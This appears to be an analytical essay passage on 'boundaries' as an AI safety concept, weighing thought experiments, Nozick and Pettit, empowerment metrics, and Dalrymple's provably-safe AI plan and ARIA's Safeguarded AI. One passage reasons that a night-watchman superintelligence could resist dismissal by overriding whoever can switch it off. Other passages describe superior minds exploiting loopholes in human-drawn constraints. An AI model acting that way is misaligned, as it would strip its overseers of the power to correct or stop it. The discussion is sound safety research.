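The table applies these cases to the widow. It assumes that the surfaces through which she breathes, eats and drinks belong to her boundary.

| What happens | Infiltration into the widow | Her decision rule | Other people's boundaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone encases her house in concrete | None | Works until she dies of thirst | Intact |
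| Someone destroys her food sources | None | Works until she starves | Intact, unless they include farmers' fields |
| Someone kills her family | None, since the news reaches her through her senses | Keeps working | Crossed |
| Someone secretly hurts minds she would care about | None | Works exactly as before | Crossed, if the rule protects the new minds |
| The automated economy stops | None | Works until supplies run out | Intact |

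If infiltration were the only measure, the concrete would improve her protection, because it keeps out visitors and their viruses.

Dalrymple's criterion is whether an action makes a simple model of a person predict badly, and it handles the concrete example better. He thinks enclosing the house probably pierces the boundary, because people can typically walk from one nearby street to another, and a model based on this will now be wrong. But he adds that if the person is already effectively imprisoned, more concrete makes no difference.

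How badly the model fails depends on what it predicts. Suppose it gives the widow a 30 per cent chance of being out of the house at noon. Once she is sealed in, a better-informed model would predict with certainty that she is at home, and the gap between the two models is log₂(1/0.7), or about 0.5 bits a day. For a recluse who is out at noon one day in a hundred, the gap is log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.015 bits. By this measure, walling in the recluse is about 35 times less serious than walling in the widow, even though both lose the ability to leave.

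Dalrymple could answer that his model, as he words it, describes what people are *able* to do. The right test is then what would happen if the recluse tried to leave, and the model fails that test for her as badly as for anybody. John Locke made the same distinction in the seventeenth century with the example of a man who willingly stays in a room talking to a friend, without knowing that someone has locked the door and he isn't free to go.

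This reading supports the verdict on the concrete but casts doubt on the verdict on food. Dalrymple says that destroying someone's food sources is "almost surely not" a piercing, presumably because a model of the human body correctly predicts that a person who eats nothing will starve. But people can typically feed themselves by walking to a shop, and a model that assumes this fails when the food is gone, just as a model that assumes they can walk about fails when the street is gone. The two verdicts differ only because whoever built the simple model chose to include the ability to walk about and leave out the ability to find food.

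A rule that protects everyone already forbids killing the widow's family, so that case is easier than it looks. Isolating her is a harder case. A superior mind could offer her sister a very good job in Australia and pay each of her neighbours generously to move away, and they would all be delighted to go. One reply in the thread under Lakin's post was that such things probably do hurt most people emotionally, but that the hurt depends on the person's interpretations and beliefs, which are in principle flexible. That is a poor reason to let a mind isolate her, because the same could be said of nearly any loss that doesn't harm the body. It would also give a mind that found her grief inconvenient grounds to work on changing her beliefs.

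In Cederborg's case, a man called Bob tries to hurt a man called Steve by secretly creating minds that Steve would care about and mistreating them. Bob remembers what sort of minds those are from before anyone built the protecting AI, so he needs no information from inside Steve's membrane. Steve never finds out, so nothing he does or feels becomes harder to predict. Infiltration, exfiltration and Dalrymple's prediction gap are therefore all zero. Most people would mind very much if someone secretly tortured their children, even if they would never hear of it. But people who think that only experiences can be good or bad for someone will say that Bob has harmed the minds he created and not Steve.

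Whether an AI harms people when it stops running the economy depends on the date from which the harm is measured. Dalrymple says that failing to help isn't a counterfactual impact, and on the day the machines stop, the AI merely ceases to help. But if the harm is measured from before the AI took over the farms and the waterworks, its actions as a whole leave people far worse off. The commenter who proposed the case accepted that boundaries are important, but concluded that no finite set of prohibitions would ensure humanity's survival. A reply, apparently Lakin's, was that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be theft, because a promise changes how the other party plans. That reply doesn't cover an AI that made no promise, just as a supermarket can drive every other shop in town out of business and then close without breaking a promise to anyone.

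### Moving the boundary outward

A natural reply to these cases is that the boundary was drawn too tightly. Critch's examples include a garden fence, and Lakin suggests that people might also formalise and enforce the boundaries of physical property. One participant in the thread proposed that a person's membrane has several dimensions, some of which extend to what she cares about and what her survival depends on.

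Including the widow's house in the protected sphere gives her only limited protection. The mind would be trespassing if it poured concrete against her walls, but it could buy the pavement, the lane and the gardens on either side, then build a solid wall one inch beyond her property and stay within its rights.

Property rights don't secure her food either. When someone suggested that a membrane that included property rights would cover food sources, the original questioner pointed out that his food sources belong to a farmer. The farmer can sell, and a mind that bought all the farms in a region could plough the crops under without violating anyone's property rights. Even without destroying crops, it could make food unaffordable as a distant consequence of something else it was doing, as another commenter worried.

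To protect a person from being controlled through their surroundings, the boundary would have to cover whatever they depend on or care about, regardless of who owns it. But other people depend on and care about the same things. In *A necessary membrane formalism feature*, Cederborg gives the example of a historical monument. If Steve cares deeply that AI systems treat the monument one way, and someone else cares just as deeply that they treat it another way, no AI can respect both membranes.

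The trouble grows quickly with numbers. Suppose that any given change to a town touches something that each resident cares about with a probability of 1 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that it touches nobody is 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of residents:

| Residents | Chance that a change crosses nobody's boundary |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

In a town of a thousand people, the rule would allow only about one change in 23,000, and it would block most of what people now do to one another every day.

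These cases support the commenter's doubt that any precise membrane could be both useful and safe. A narrow one permits the concrete, while a wide one becomes a rule of implied consent. The commenter suspected that Lakin's post stayed abstract because any particular definition would face one of these objections.

One participant looked for a middle way between the two by giving a person many membranes with different weights. On this view, two friends who work well together form a system with its own membrane, and so do a family, a company and a city. Each gets some weight, though individual people should get most of it. The loss would then at least count when the mind moves the widow's neighbours away. Someone asked why the designers shouldn't just set the weights by hand, and the participant answered that this might work as a backstop but would raise questions about dogs and about people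 outside the protected group.

The participant also noticed that some of these larger membranes should dissolve. The widow and her sister were once close, and they ended that closeness themselves. A protector would have to distinguish a friendship that two people ended from one that a third party ended for them, which it can't do from the current strength of the connection. The weights also bring back trade-offs that a boundary was supposed to exclude. If a friendship counts for a hundredth of a person, a mind may break many friendships before the total looks serious.

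Cederborg describes another proposal of Dalrymple's that runs into the second half of the dilemma. Under it, people negotiating over what a powerful AI should do may consider only *Pareto improvements*, meaning actions that leave some people better off and nobody worse off than if the AI didn't exist. Cederborg imagines a man called Gregg who regards most people as heretics and sincerely believes that any AI powerful enough to punish heretics as much as possible must do so. For Gregg, a world run by an AI that neglects this duty is worse than a world with no AI. A second man has the same morality but thinks Gregg is the heretic. Each finds any AI that spares the other unacceptable, and neither wants one that punishes everybody. Two such people among billions are enough to rule out every action.

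He thinks the same two people show that Critch can't find a fallback everyone would accept behind a veil of ignorance, unless the veil turns Gregg into somebody else. That seems too quick, because Critch could refuse to count a person's disapproval of what happens to others as a loss to that person. Carlsmith's meddling preferences are of this kind, and Gregg's is an extreme one. But the widow's concern for her sister is also about what happens to someone else, so if the rule ignores Gregg's outrage on these grounds, it has to ignore her concern too, which makes the boundary narrow again.

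Real legal systems take a middle course in this dilemma. They recognise thousands of particular overlaps, such as rights of way, limits on noise and rules about blocking a neighbour's light, and they change these rules when people find new ways to disturb each other. The result is in effect a detailed code of implied consent, and it works fairly well, but legislators wrote it slowly, in response to neighbours of roughly equal ability. The commenter's complaint still applies, because the code determines what is allowed and the concept of a membrane adds little to it.

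### A duty to keep the environment hospitable

Dalrymple responds by leaving the boundary where it is and adding some positive duties. He says that, as well as prohibitions, an AI safety agenda will have to specify "a handful" of constructive goals, such as clean water, sustenance and a hospitable atmosphere.

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* gives a more general version in its joint condition for survival, which requires both the decision rule and the situation rule, which predicts a person's surroundings, to stay valid. Critch doesn't impose this condition on anyone, but one can easily turn it into a duty that a superior mind must not create surroundings in which the widow's decision rule stops working.

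This duty forbids sealing a person in her house, causing a famine or halting the economy, because each ends her decision rule. It doesn't require anyone to decide who owns the pavement or the wheat.

But suppose the mind cuts a hatch in the concrete and sends in fresh air, water and three good meals a day. The widow goes on living, and a general enough decision rule still describes her equally well as she eats, sleeps, reads and bangs on the wall. The situation rule becomes more accurate, since a sealed house is much easier to predict than a street. Both rules could stay valid for thirty years. A well-run prison therefore meets the formal condition for a hospitable environment and also fits Dalrymple's three examples.

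A more particular decision rule could avoid this by describing the widow as a woman who walks to the shop on Tuesdays and comes home with gin. The concrete would break that rule, but so would the empty shelf. A duty to preserve the rule would therefore require the mind to keep gin in stock, and would require the same of the old shopkeeper if it applied to him. Someone has to decide which parts of a life the surroundings must support, so that the rule is neither so general that a prisoner satisfies it nor so particular that it protects every habit.

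Even simple physical standards can permit large changes. Outdoor air contains roughly 430 parts per million of carbon dioxide, while British workplace rules allow an average of 5,000 over an eight-hour shift, and both levels might count as hospitable. A mind that found it useful to change the atmosphere, and whose only duty was to stay within the workplace limit, could raise carbon dioxide most of the way to that limit.

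If the superior mind sets the standard for acceptable surroundings, the standard doesn't restrain it. If each person sets her own, people's protected spheres overlap again, as when a widow likes a cold house and her lodger a warm one. Comparing a person's surroundings with how they would have been without the mind avoids both problems, and it rules out enclosing her in concrete, even with a hatch. But the comparison gets harder to make every year, because after the mind has run the farms for half a century, nobody can say what farming would look like without it.

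The remaining option is some public authority. One commenter under Lakin's post wanted to keep such matters away from AI systems altogether. On this view, a system that designs computer chips needn't consider chemicals that leak from the factory, because governments are responsible for that. This works for systems with narrow tasks, and it depends on the government keeping enough power to enforce its decisions.

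### Surrounding a person lawfully

In a footnote to the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick raises the problem of the concrete house, or one very close to it. He grants that surrounding an individual is a difficulty for a libertarian theory in which every road and street has a private owner. Someone could buy all the land around a person, leaving him no way out without trespassing, and never touch him or take anything he owns.

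He argues that it is not enough for people to secure a right of exit before they go anywhere. A rich and malicious enemy could still trap someone who had forgotten to buy one, and a right to leave one place doesn't settle where the person may go next. Enemies who buy up a large enough area can surround anybody. He adds that a theory of rights cannot depend on whether people have helicopters to escape in. A superior mind could surround a person in the same way, though it might not be malicious.

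Nozick deals with the problem by limiting property rights. Following Locke, he holds that nobody may acquire or keep a thing in a way that makes others worse off than they would have been if it had stayed free for all to use. A person therefore may not appropriate the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes. The same limit applies if his water hole becomes the only one because the others dry up through no fault of his. French law similarly lets the owner of a plot with no way out to a public road demand a passage across the neighbours' property, in return for compensation.

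These are good answers to the concrete and the ploughed-up wheat, but they depend on comparing how well off people are in two situations, and a rule about who crossed a boundary can't supply that comparison. They also don't apply to the gin shop, since the widow is hardly in the position of someone dying of thirst in a desert.

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defines *domination* as a capacity to interfere arbitrarily in choices that another person is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when whoever interferes doesn't have to consider the other person's interests or opinions. The capacity is enough even if it is never used, so a master dominates his servant even if he always leaves him alone. Pettit also counts taking away someone's options as interference. On his account, the mind interferes with the widow when it clears the shelf, although nothing crosses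 her boundary.

On Pettit's account, people in the automated economy are unfree as soon as the AI could stop the machines and nobody could prevent it or make it answer for doing so, even if it goes on feeding them forever. Trouble shows up much later on the other accounts. Every measure of boundary crossings stays at zero while people hand over the farms, the power stations and the waterworks, and even when the machines stop.

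Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter, who defend the older idea of freedom as the absence of interference, object that freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, a servant loses very little freedom if his master is almost certain never to interfere. This objection has some force when the master is human, but it is weaker here because it depends on a reliable estimate of how the mind will behave, and people who could make that estimate confidently would hardly need a boundary. Someone who accepts the objection still has reason to want outside checks on the mind, to make interference unlikely.

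Pettit's standard may, however, be too demanding for this problem. A mind far more capable than any human will nearly always be *able* to interfere with people. Under Pettit's standard, it dominates them unless they can effectively control how it uses that ability, and a rule the mind follows voluntarily wouldn't count as control.

### Measuring what a person can bring about

There is a quantity in information theory that does register confinement. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, measure an agent's control over its surroundings by how much information its actions can carry to its own later perceptions. In Critch's letters, with n for the number of steps that pass in between:

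Empowerment = max over p(A) of I(A at time t; P at time t + n)

The maximum is the highest figure that any way of choosing among the actions can give. It depends on what the person could do rather than on her habits, so the recluse scores the same as her sociable neighbour.

When actions have certain results, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results the person can tell apart. Suppose the widow is in a hall and has to leave it by one of its doors, and infiltration is zero throughout:

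| Situation | Empowerment in bits |
| --- | --- |
| Four usable doors to four different places | 2 |
| Two usable doors | 1 |
| Two usable doors, but one time in ten she ends up where the other leads | 0.53 |
| One usable door | 0 |
| Four usable doors to rooms that look identical | 0 |

Locking three of the four doors lowers the person's empowerment by 2 bits but doesn't change Critch's two measures. This is because infiltration measures what gets into her from outside, while empowerment measures how much her actions can affect what she later senses of the world.

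The measure still needs a boundary to distinguish the widow's actions from her perceptions. It also needs a choice of n. Over the next ten seconds, the concrete barely limits her, since she can still walk to the kitchen or switch on the lamp. The loss appears only over the hours or days in which she would have gone somewhere.

A more basic objection is that empowerment counts differences regardless of whether they matter. If the widow had a television with 1,024 channels in her sealed house, choosing a channel would alone yield 10 bits, five times as much as the four doors. The measure also doesn't help in Cederborg's case, because nothing Bob does to the hidden minds ever changes what Steve can perceive.

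A mind that tried to *increase* her empowerment would have a reason to remove the gin from her shelf, because a sober woman with a healthy liver can bring about more over the next twenty years than a drunk one. People also often give up power on purpose, when they have a child, take religious vows or retire, and such a mind would count each of these choices as damage. A limit that only forbids the mind to *reduce* her options, including by taking away the gin, avoids most of these problems.

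Giving one person more options can also leave another with fewer. *When Empowerment Disempowers* by Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) finds that in simulated grid worlds with more than one human, an assistant trained to increase one human's empowerment can sharply reduce another's influence. Training it on their joint empowerment eases the problem, but leaves the human it was meant to assist somewhat worse off.

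Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham try to meet several of these objections in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). They define a person's power by her ability to pursue a wide variety of possible goals, so a thousand television channels should add little if most of those goals lie outside the house. They allow for people's limited rationality and for social norms, and they combine everyone's power into a risk-averse total that gives extra weight to those who have least. An AI system would maximise this total only "softly", favouring better actions without always choosing the best one. They suggest that such an objective might be beneficial and safer than maximising people's utility directly.

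This describes what the widow loses in the concrete better than anything in the boundary literature. But it loses what Critch wanted from boundaries, because somebody has to list the possible goals and decide how to add one person's power to another's, and strangers who share no values might well disagree about both. A mind that maximises total power may also take from one person to give to others, which boundaries were meant to forbid.

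People can lose power without any person or AI intending it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI systems take over these roles, the pressure to serve human interests weakens, and people may find it increasingly hard to steer these institutions. People who own or command obedient AI systems could use them to defend their interests, but the paper expects competition to work against this, since firms and governments that keep humans in charge may lose to those that don't. How strong that competition will be is an empirical question. If the paper is right, people could come to depend on an automated economy without any AI being treacherous, through a long series of sales, votes and sensible decisions to save money, none of which crosses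 anyone's boundary.

### Patching the holes

Each of these cases suggests a repair. A designer can add a right of exit, a list of necessities, a duty to continue any upkeep that people rely on, and a membrane for every newly created mind. Cederborg concedes that one could patch the hole Bob uses, but argues in *A necessary membrane formalism feature* that patching doesn't protect Steve from a sufficiently clever AI that wants to hurt him.

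If there is any way to hurt Steve without piercing his membrane, an AI can, without contradiction, want both to hurt him and to leave the membrane intact. Building respect for the membrane into the AI's goals therefore doesn't help. The designers can close only the holes in this protection that humans can find, and a superior mind can think of others that no human would. Cederborg compares this to keeping a powerful AI in a box that humans designed. Even if the designers knew they had closed every hole a human could find, Steve would have little reason to feel safe.

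Cederborg concludes that the protection has to begin earlier, when the AI adopts its preferences. The AI he describes acts on its own authority and takes its goals from billions of people, applying the same rules to each. In the process, it adopts preferences *about Steve*. Steve's membrane can stop the AI from adopting a wish to hurt him only if it extends to that step. Cederborg calls this the extended membrane feature. Everyone can have it without contradiction, because it covers which preferences the AI adopts and not what happens in the world. Two people can each have a say over the preferences that concern them, even though they could never both get what they want for the monument.

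He claims only that the feature is necessary. Steve might have it and still hate what the AI does to the monument. The feature is useful because a designer can reject any proposal that clearly lacks it, even if many other proposals are hard to judge. Gregg's reactions can rule out proposals in the same way. Gregg wants most people to suffer as much as possible, so any proposal he is happy with should be rejected. His unhappiness doesn't show that a proposal is good, because he would also reject an AI that tortured everybody, himself included.

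The feature would help the widow too, although nobody wants to hurt her. If the mind takes its goals from other people, some of whom will want her to stop drinking, she would have a say over whether it adopts that wish. But a preference can affect her without referring to her. Someone may want no shop in her street to sell gin, and she may be the only person there who buys any. The designers would need a test for which preferences are about her, and a clever mind could look for loopholes in that test as well.

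As Cederborg says, the argument that a membrane would fail assumes a clever AI that already wants to hurt someone. An AI that doesn't care about the widow won't search for ways to make her miserable, so a list of necessities and a right of exit, carefully drawn up by humans, could save her life.

Still, a mind can look for loopholes without wishing anyone harm. If it wants the land under her house and may not force her to move, it will look for permitted ways to make her leave. The mind that cleared the shelf meant her well. It acted through the shop because her water, post and brain were off limits.

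## Refraining from crossings and preventing crossings by others

Everything so far concerns what a superior mind may itself do to the widow. Somebody else could still drug her water, and a mind that had only promised to keep out of her life could let it happen. Dalrymple went further in a January 2023 comment, which Lakin quotes in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*. He named his favourite goal for a powerful AI as "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", which he thought much less ambitious than "human values". But defending a boundary is a different duty from not crossing one, and sometimes a mind can defend a boundary only by crossing one.

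### One needle against five infections

Suppose a man is about to release a dangerous virus in a block of flats where five people live. One of them, a widow, had the disease as a child, and a superior mind could use a few drops of her blood to make a treatment that all five would gladly take. It asks her for some and she refuses, but it could still take the blood while she sleeps, without her noticing.

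If the needle counts as 1 point of boundary violation and each infection as 1,000 (the weights are invented), taking the sleeping woman's blood gives a total of 1, and not taking it gives 5,000, because five people fall ill. A mind that aims for the lowest total takes the blood, while a mind that may not cross boundaries leaves her asleep.

Nozick drew this contrast in the third chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He called the first approach a "utilitarianism of rights" because it treats violations the way utilitarians treat suffering, as a quantity to reduce. In his example, a mob will rampage through part of a town unless somebody punishes an innocent man. Punishing him would reduce the total number of violations. Nozick instead regards rights as *side constraints*, which limit what each agent may do in pursuit of any goal, including protecting rights, because people lead separate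 lives. The widow and her five neighbours do not form a larger person who comes out ahead when she loses a little and they gain a lot.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler found such constraints puzzling because they treat crossing a boundary as very bad, yet forbid anyone to do it once to prevent five worse crossings. One answer is that the widow can demand something of each agent who deals with her, and that danger to other people doesn't weaken her demand. I find that fairly convincing for five infections and much less so for five million. Nozick left open whether constraints give way when the alternative is a catastrophe.

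There is also a practical argument for constraints on a superior mind. Suppose each of a town's 1,000 residents suffers two minor crossings a year from other people, at 1 point each, and locking a resident in a separate house for good counts as 50 points. After 25 years the minor crossings would total 50,000 points, the same as locking everyone up. Over any longer period, locking everyone up gives the lower total. A designer can raise the weight for confinement, but every other weight has to be right as well, because the mind will look for whichever trade adds the fewest points.

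Lakin encountered this problem in the comments under his compilation. A critic said that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been ethical, even though it would have crossed a boundary. Someone, apparently Lakin, wondered in reply whether the theory would need something like "minimize net boundary violations", but disliked how close this came to utilitarianism.

The Hitler case doesn't require that step. Killing an aggressor to stop his aggression is different from using a bystander, and most people who believe in constraints, Nozick included, allow force in defence. That gives three possible instructions for the mind, which come apart as follows:

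| Option | Only refrain | Refrain, but defend | Minimise the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warn the five residents | Allowed | Required | Required |
| Seize the man's arm as he opens the flask | Forbidden | Required | Required |
| Take the widow's blood | Forbidden | Forbidden | Required |
| Lock the whole town up for good | Forbidden | Forbidden | Required, if the weights favour it |

The middle column is the most attractive, but it requires the mind to know who counts as an aggressor. A child who unknowingly carries the virus is as much a source of infection as the man with the flask, and the mind can't tell them apart by counting bits. Nozick discussed innocent people who endanger others and admitted that he was tiptoeing around the issue.

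### A plan that has to come with a proof

Dalrymple's plan of December 2022 was a way to get defence out of a very capable AI without trusting its judgement. He called it the Open Agency Architecture, and Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), explain the name by comparing the system to an international organisation, with separate parts that people can inspect, rather than to a single agent. Dalrymple proofread their account. Simplified, the plan goes like this:

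1. People and AI systems write a formal model of the world, from quantum chemistry up to everyday objects. The people have to understand it as well as they understand existing science.
2. Representatives of the people affected state, in the language of the model, what must not happen and a few things they want done. AI systems then look for courses of events that meet every condition and that people would hate anyway.
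3. An AI system searches for a plan that works inside the model, and a checking program tries to prove that the plan meets the safety conditions. Clever AI may suggest where to look for a proof, which speeds up the search, but it can't affect what counts as one.
4. The representatives compare the plan with how things would go without it, decide together whether to adopt it, and run it for a limited time.

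Boundaries come in at the second step. Dalrymple's bet about the safety conditions is the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* ("deontic" means "concerning duty"). As Dalrymple (davidad) states it, there is a set of features that meets all of these conditions:

- They are features of finite trajectories in the world-model, meaning courses of events over a limited time, and each feature is a number.
- Humans can understand them.
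- If all of them are near 0, we can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable. (Existential safety means that humanity avoids extinction and comparable disasters.)
- Bringing all of them to 0 is feasible with high probability, using technologies that are scientifically accessible.

One such feature might be a score for crossings into the widow's body over the next ten years. The last two conditions are in tension, because a longer list of features makes safety more likely but a perfect score harder to reach. For example, no plan could satisfy a list that forbids guests to breathe in her kitchen. The hypothesis is that some list is both strict enough and possible to satisfy. It doesn't specify the list, but Dalrymple cited Critch and Garrabrant's progress on boundaries as a large part of his reason for optimism.

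He told Kolly and Segerie that you can know almost nothing about music and still be confident that your hearing is safe, as long as the sound stays below 80 decibels. The analogy suits what he wants, which is a simple limit that doesn't require a theory of beauty. But people found the decibel limit by studying damaged ears, and nobody has a similar record of people damaged by a superior mind.

The model in the first step is a set of models, since nobody knows which is right, and a plan has to pass under every one of them. The theory behind this, *infra-Bayesianism*, combines ordinary probabilities with uncertainty that cannot be quantified. Suppose the limit on the chance of a crossing is 1 per cent, and three models that fit the evidence put a plan's chance at 0.1, 0.2 and 2.1 per cent. The average is 0.8 per cent, but the plan fails because the third figure is over the limit.

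Dalrymple thought the whole modelling project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A sceptical reader of Kolly and Segerie's post found that very implausible, and couldn't see how anyone would use the method to build even a provably safe robot factory. Dalrymple answers such worries by saying that if one of his hypotheses is false, people will find out before they switch anything on, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. That seems right if the problem is that nobody can find a proof, but it is less clear for the deontic hypothesis, since a list of features can look sufficient and pass every check yet still leave out something that matters.

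*Safety First* (Lakin, 2024) presents the hypothesis as a claim that avoiding disaster is separable from getting everything people want, and so can come first. One reader doubted that the two need separating, arguing that if you have enough control over an AI to stop it killing everyone, you can also tell it to do nothing that a language model thinks people would dislike, at least without checking first. The reader conceded that a language model's opinion probably wouldn't hold up on its own against an AI searching hard for loopholes. This weakness is the argument for a short formal list. The same reader pointed out that a manual on keeping everything in your care alive, "The Orangutan Edition", might run to only a few hundred pages, so not killing people takes comparatively little to specify. That is true, but orangutans in a zoo are kept alive without being free.

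Dalrymple's criterion would probably rule out a system that walls people in like zoo animals, because that would pierce their boundaries. He also wanted the conditions to guarantee some minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. Beyond that, the protection comes from the people who approve the plan and from its time limit. Kolly and Segerie give a week as an example of how long the top-level system might run. Dalrymple's own text suggests that the founding coalition might choose some number of decades, so a mistake could last that long. A vote might not help the widow either, because most of her neighbours might want someone to stop her drinking gin.

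### Why violence and pandemics but not cancer

Dalrymple's view that the plan would work against violence and pandemics, but probably not against cancer, depends on where each threat starts. A bullet and a virus start outside the widow, so a guardian can stop the bullet or filter the air before anything reaches her, and her score for crossings stays at 0. A tumour grows from her own cells, so it can start without affecting the score. To remove it, the guardian would have to go inside her, which would count as a crossing.

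The line between external threats and internal disease is blurred. Human papillomaviruses cause nearly all cervical cancers, and a guardian that kept viruses out would prevent those. Asbestos fibres and tobacco smoke, which also cause cancer, come from outside too. So does gin, which raises the risk of several cancers, but the widow chooses to drink it. Once a pandemic virus is inside her, treating the infection means entering her body, just as treating a tumour does, and vaccination means entering it while she is well. Without some way of recording her permission, the plan can act against a pandemic only outside her body.

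One could also draw boundaries inside the body. Kolly and Segerie say the safety conditions would cover boundaries at various levels of the world-model, and a spreading tumour breaks through the layers between tissues. If each organ has a protected boundary, cancer becomes a violation that the guardian must prevent. But the guardian would then have a standing reason to operate on people, and it would be protecting organs, such as the widow's liver, from the person they belong to.

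### Withholding a cure

A commenter under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* asked Dalrymple whether you pierce somebody's boundary if she is dying and you have a cure but don't share it. He answered "definitely not", because omitting a beneficial action isn't a counterfactual impact. This follows from the way he defines piercing, as the difference an action makes to how badly a simple model of the person predicts. Write gap(a) for the model's extra error when the mind takes action a:

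piercing(a) = gap(a) − gap(nothing)

If a is "nothing", the two terms are the same, and the answer is zero however sick the person is.

Another commenter asked whether he was sure this held even if the disease is about to violate the boundary and the cure would prevent it. By the formula it does, since the formula compares what the mind does with what would happen anyway, and the disease would happen anyway. But the conditions in Dalrymple's plan are features of trajectories, not of the mind's actions, so they go up when anything crosses the widow's boundary, whatever its source. On that measure, a mind that withholds the cure while a virus infects her has failed.

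Dalrymple's plan uses both measures in turn, so the system first has a duty to refrain from crossings and later a duty to prevent them. In a footnote, he says that for a fixed period after the start, while the system builds planetary-scale infrastructure, only the effect of its own actions on the features would count. A stricter test would presumably reject every plan at that stage, since no new system could stop all the world's violence at once. After that period, the features themselves have to be near 0.

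The difference shows up in both directions. In this table the early test is that the mind must not add to the chance of a crossing, and the later test is that the chance must stay below 1 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

| What the mind does | Chance of a crossing | Change compared with doing nothing | Early test | Later test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A virus is about: nothing | 3% | None | Passes | Fails |
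| A virus is about: it filters the air in the shops | 0.5% | −2.5 points | Passes | Passes |
| No virus about: nothing | 0.1% | None | Passes | Passes |
| No virus about: it digs up the road and raises toxic dust | 0.6% | +0.5 points | Fails | Passes |

The first row contains the answer to the commenter's question: the mind is allowed to keep the cure at first, but not later. The result in the last row is less welcome. Once the test depends only on the total, the mind can use up any safety other people have created, and its own dust counts no more than anyone else's. A designer could keep both tests in force permanently. The mind would then have to prevent crossings, but could never cause one to do it. This is close to the middle column of the earlier table, except that the mind couldn't seize the man's arm either.

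### A superintelligence as night watchman

Nozick's night-watchman state protects everyone against violence, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does nothing else. Dalrymple tweeted about an AI version in 2022. In July 2025, the AI alignment researcher Eric Neyman used the name in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Lakin commented on it with a link to *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, his dialogue with Dalrymple.

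Refraining from crossings and preventing crossings by others have the same modest purpose, but they suggest different AI systems. In the August 2023 version of his plan, Dalrymple keeps the superhuman capabilities in a box and takes out only plans for bounded tasks, each with a proof that it doesn't violate people's natural boundaries. A system that prevents crossings by others has to keep watch, notice when someone is about to cross a boundary, work out what he intends, and reach him in time. Nobody would have time to check a proof of each intervention before the system had to act.

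It also has to watch people at home, because it can't find a flask in somebody's kitchen without seeing into kitchens. Suppose it observes 10 million people, 10 of whom are planning a deadly attack, and judges both the guilty and the innocent correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. It will almost certainly catch the 10, but it will also suspect about 10,000 innocent people. If it acts on every suspicion, it will break into the homes of about a thousand innocent people for each guilty one. If its goal is to minimise violations, that may well be justified, because an attack could kill thousands. A watchman bound by constraints would need stronger evidence before it went in, and would sometimes arrive too late.

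Nozick saw that caring about rights doesn't by itself settle how much protection anyone is owed. He imagined an "ultraminimal" state, which claims a monopoly on force but protects only those who buy a policy. He argued that leaving the poor undefended seems inconsistent with caring so much about rights only if you assume that caring about rights means minimising violations of them. So he based his argument for protecting everybody on what the state owes to people it forbids to defend themselves. A superior mind that disarmed the widow's neighbours for her sake would owe them protection on the same grounds.

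Neyman's title calls the watchman a "first step", so somebody must eventually be able to dismiss it. A watchman designed to minimise boundary violations will expect them to increase once it has gone, which gives it a reason to stay. It could do so by crossing just one boundary, that of whoever has the authority to switch it off. A watchman constrained not to cross boundaries may not do this, whatever it expects to happen afterwards. An expiry date helps for the same reason, provided the watchman doesn't decide whether to renew it.

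Human night watchmen can also become overprotective, but they need sleep, and citizens can take them to court or vote for a different government. No court can force a watchman to comply if it is far more capable than anyone else, so people would have to set its limits correctly before it started work.

### What became of Dalrymple's plan

In 2024 Dalrymple's plan gained funding and famous supporters. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which he wrote with Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others, generalised it into an approach with three parts: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a proof anyone can check. ARIA, the British research agency, made him director of a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Its original thesis was that people could show powerful AI to be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that such AI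 should act on the world only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

Meanwhile, researchers worked directly on boundaries at workshops in February and April 2024. Lakin's list of his main posts, *Boundaries (membranes) for AI safety*, includes a retrospective on the April workshop that he wrote with Miyazono. The list also includes a post with a formal definition, but that post restates Critch's definition and predates both workshops. Neither workshop seems to have produced a specification of a person's boundary that anyone could use to check an AI's plan.

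Either Kolly or Segerie reviewed the plan's progress some time after Dalrymple had joined ARIA. The reviewer admired his success in building a coalition but worried that nobody had built a small prototype. The 2023 roadmap had included an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", a toy version of the method inside a video game. The reviewer thought that if this was easy, somebody should have done it by then, and if it was hard, people ought to know. Another reader, who had studied infra-Bayesianism for half a year under Vanessa Kosoy, one of its inventors, reported that neither of them could guess what the Super Mario phrase meant.

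Then AI systems improved faster than the programme had assumed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled the phase in which a dedicated team would have developed AI to use the programme's tools, because he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon by default. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

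Nora Ammann has since replaced him as director, and he has become a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme is turning to making society more resilient. The programme runs until the end of 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it now consists of an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to write formal models and proofs, and of applications in cybersecurity. Eight projects share £22 million, and their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android phones.

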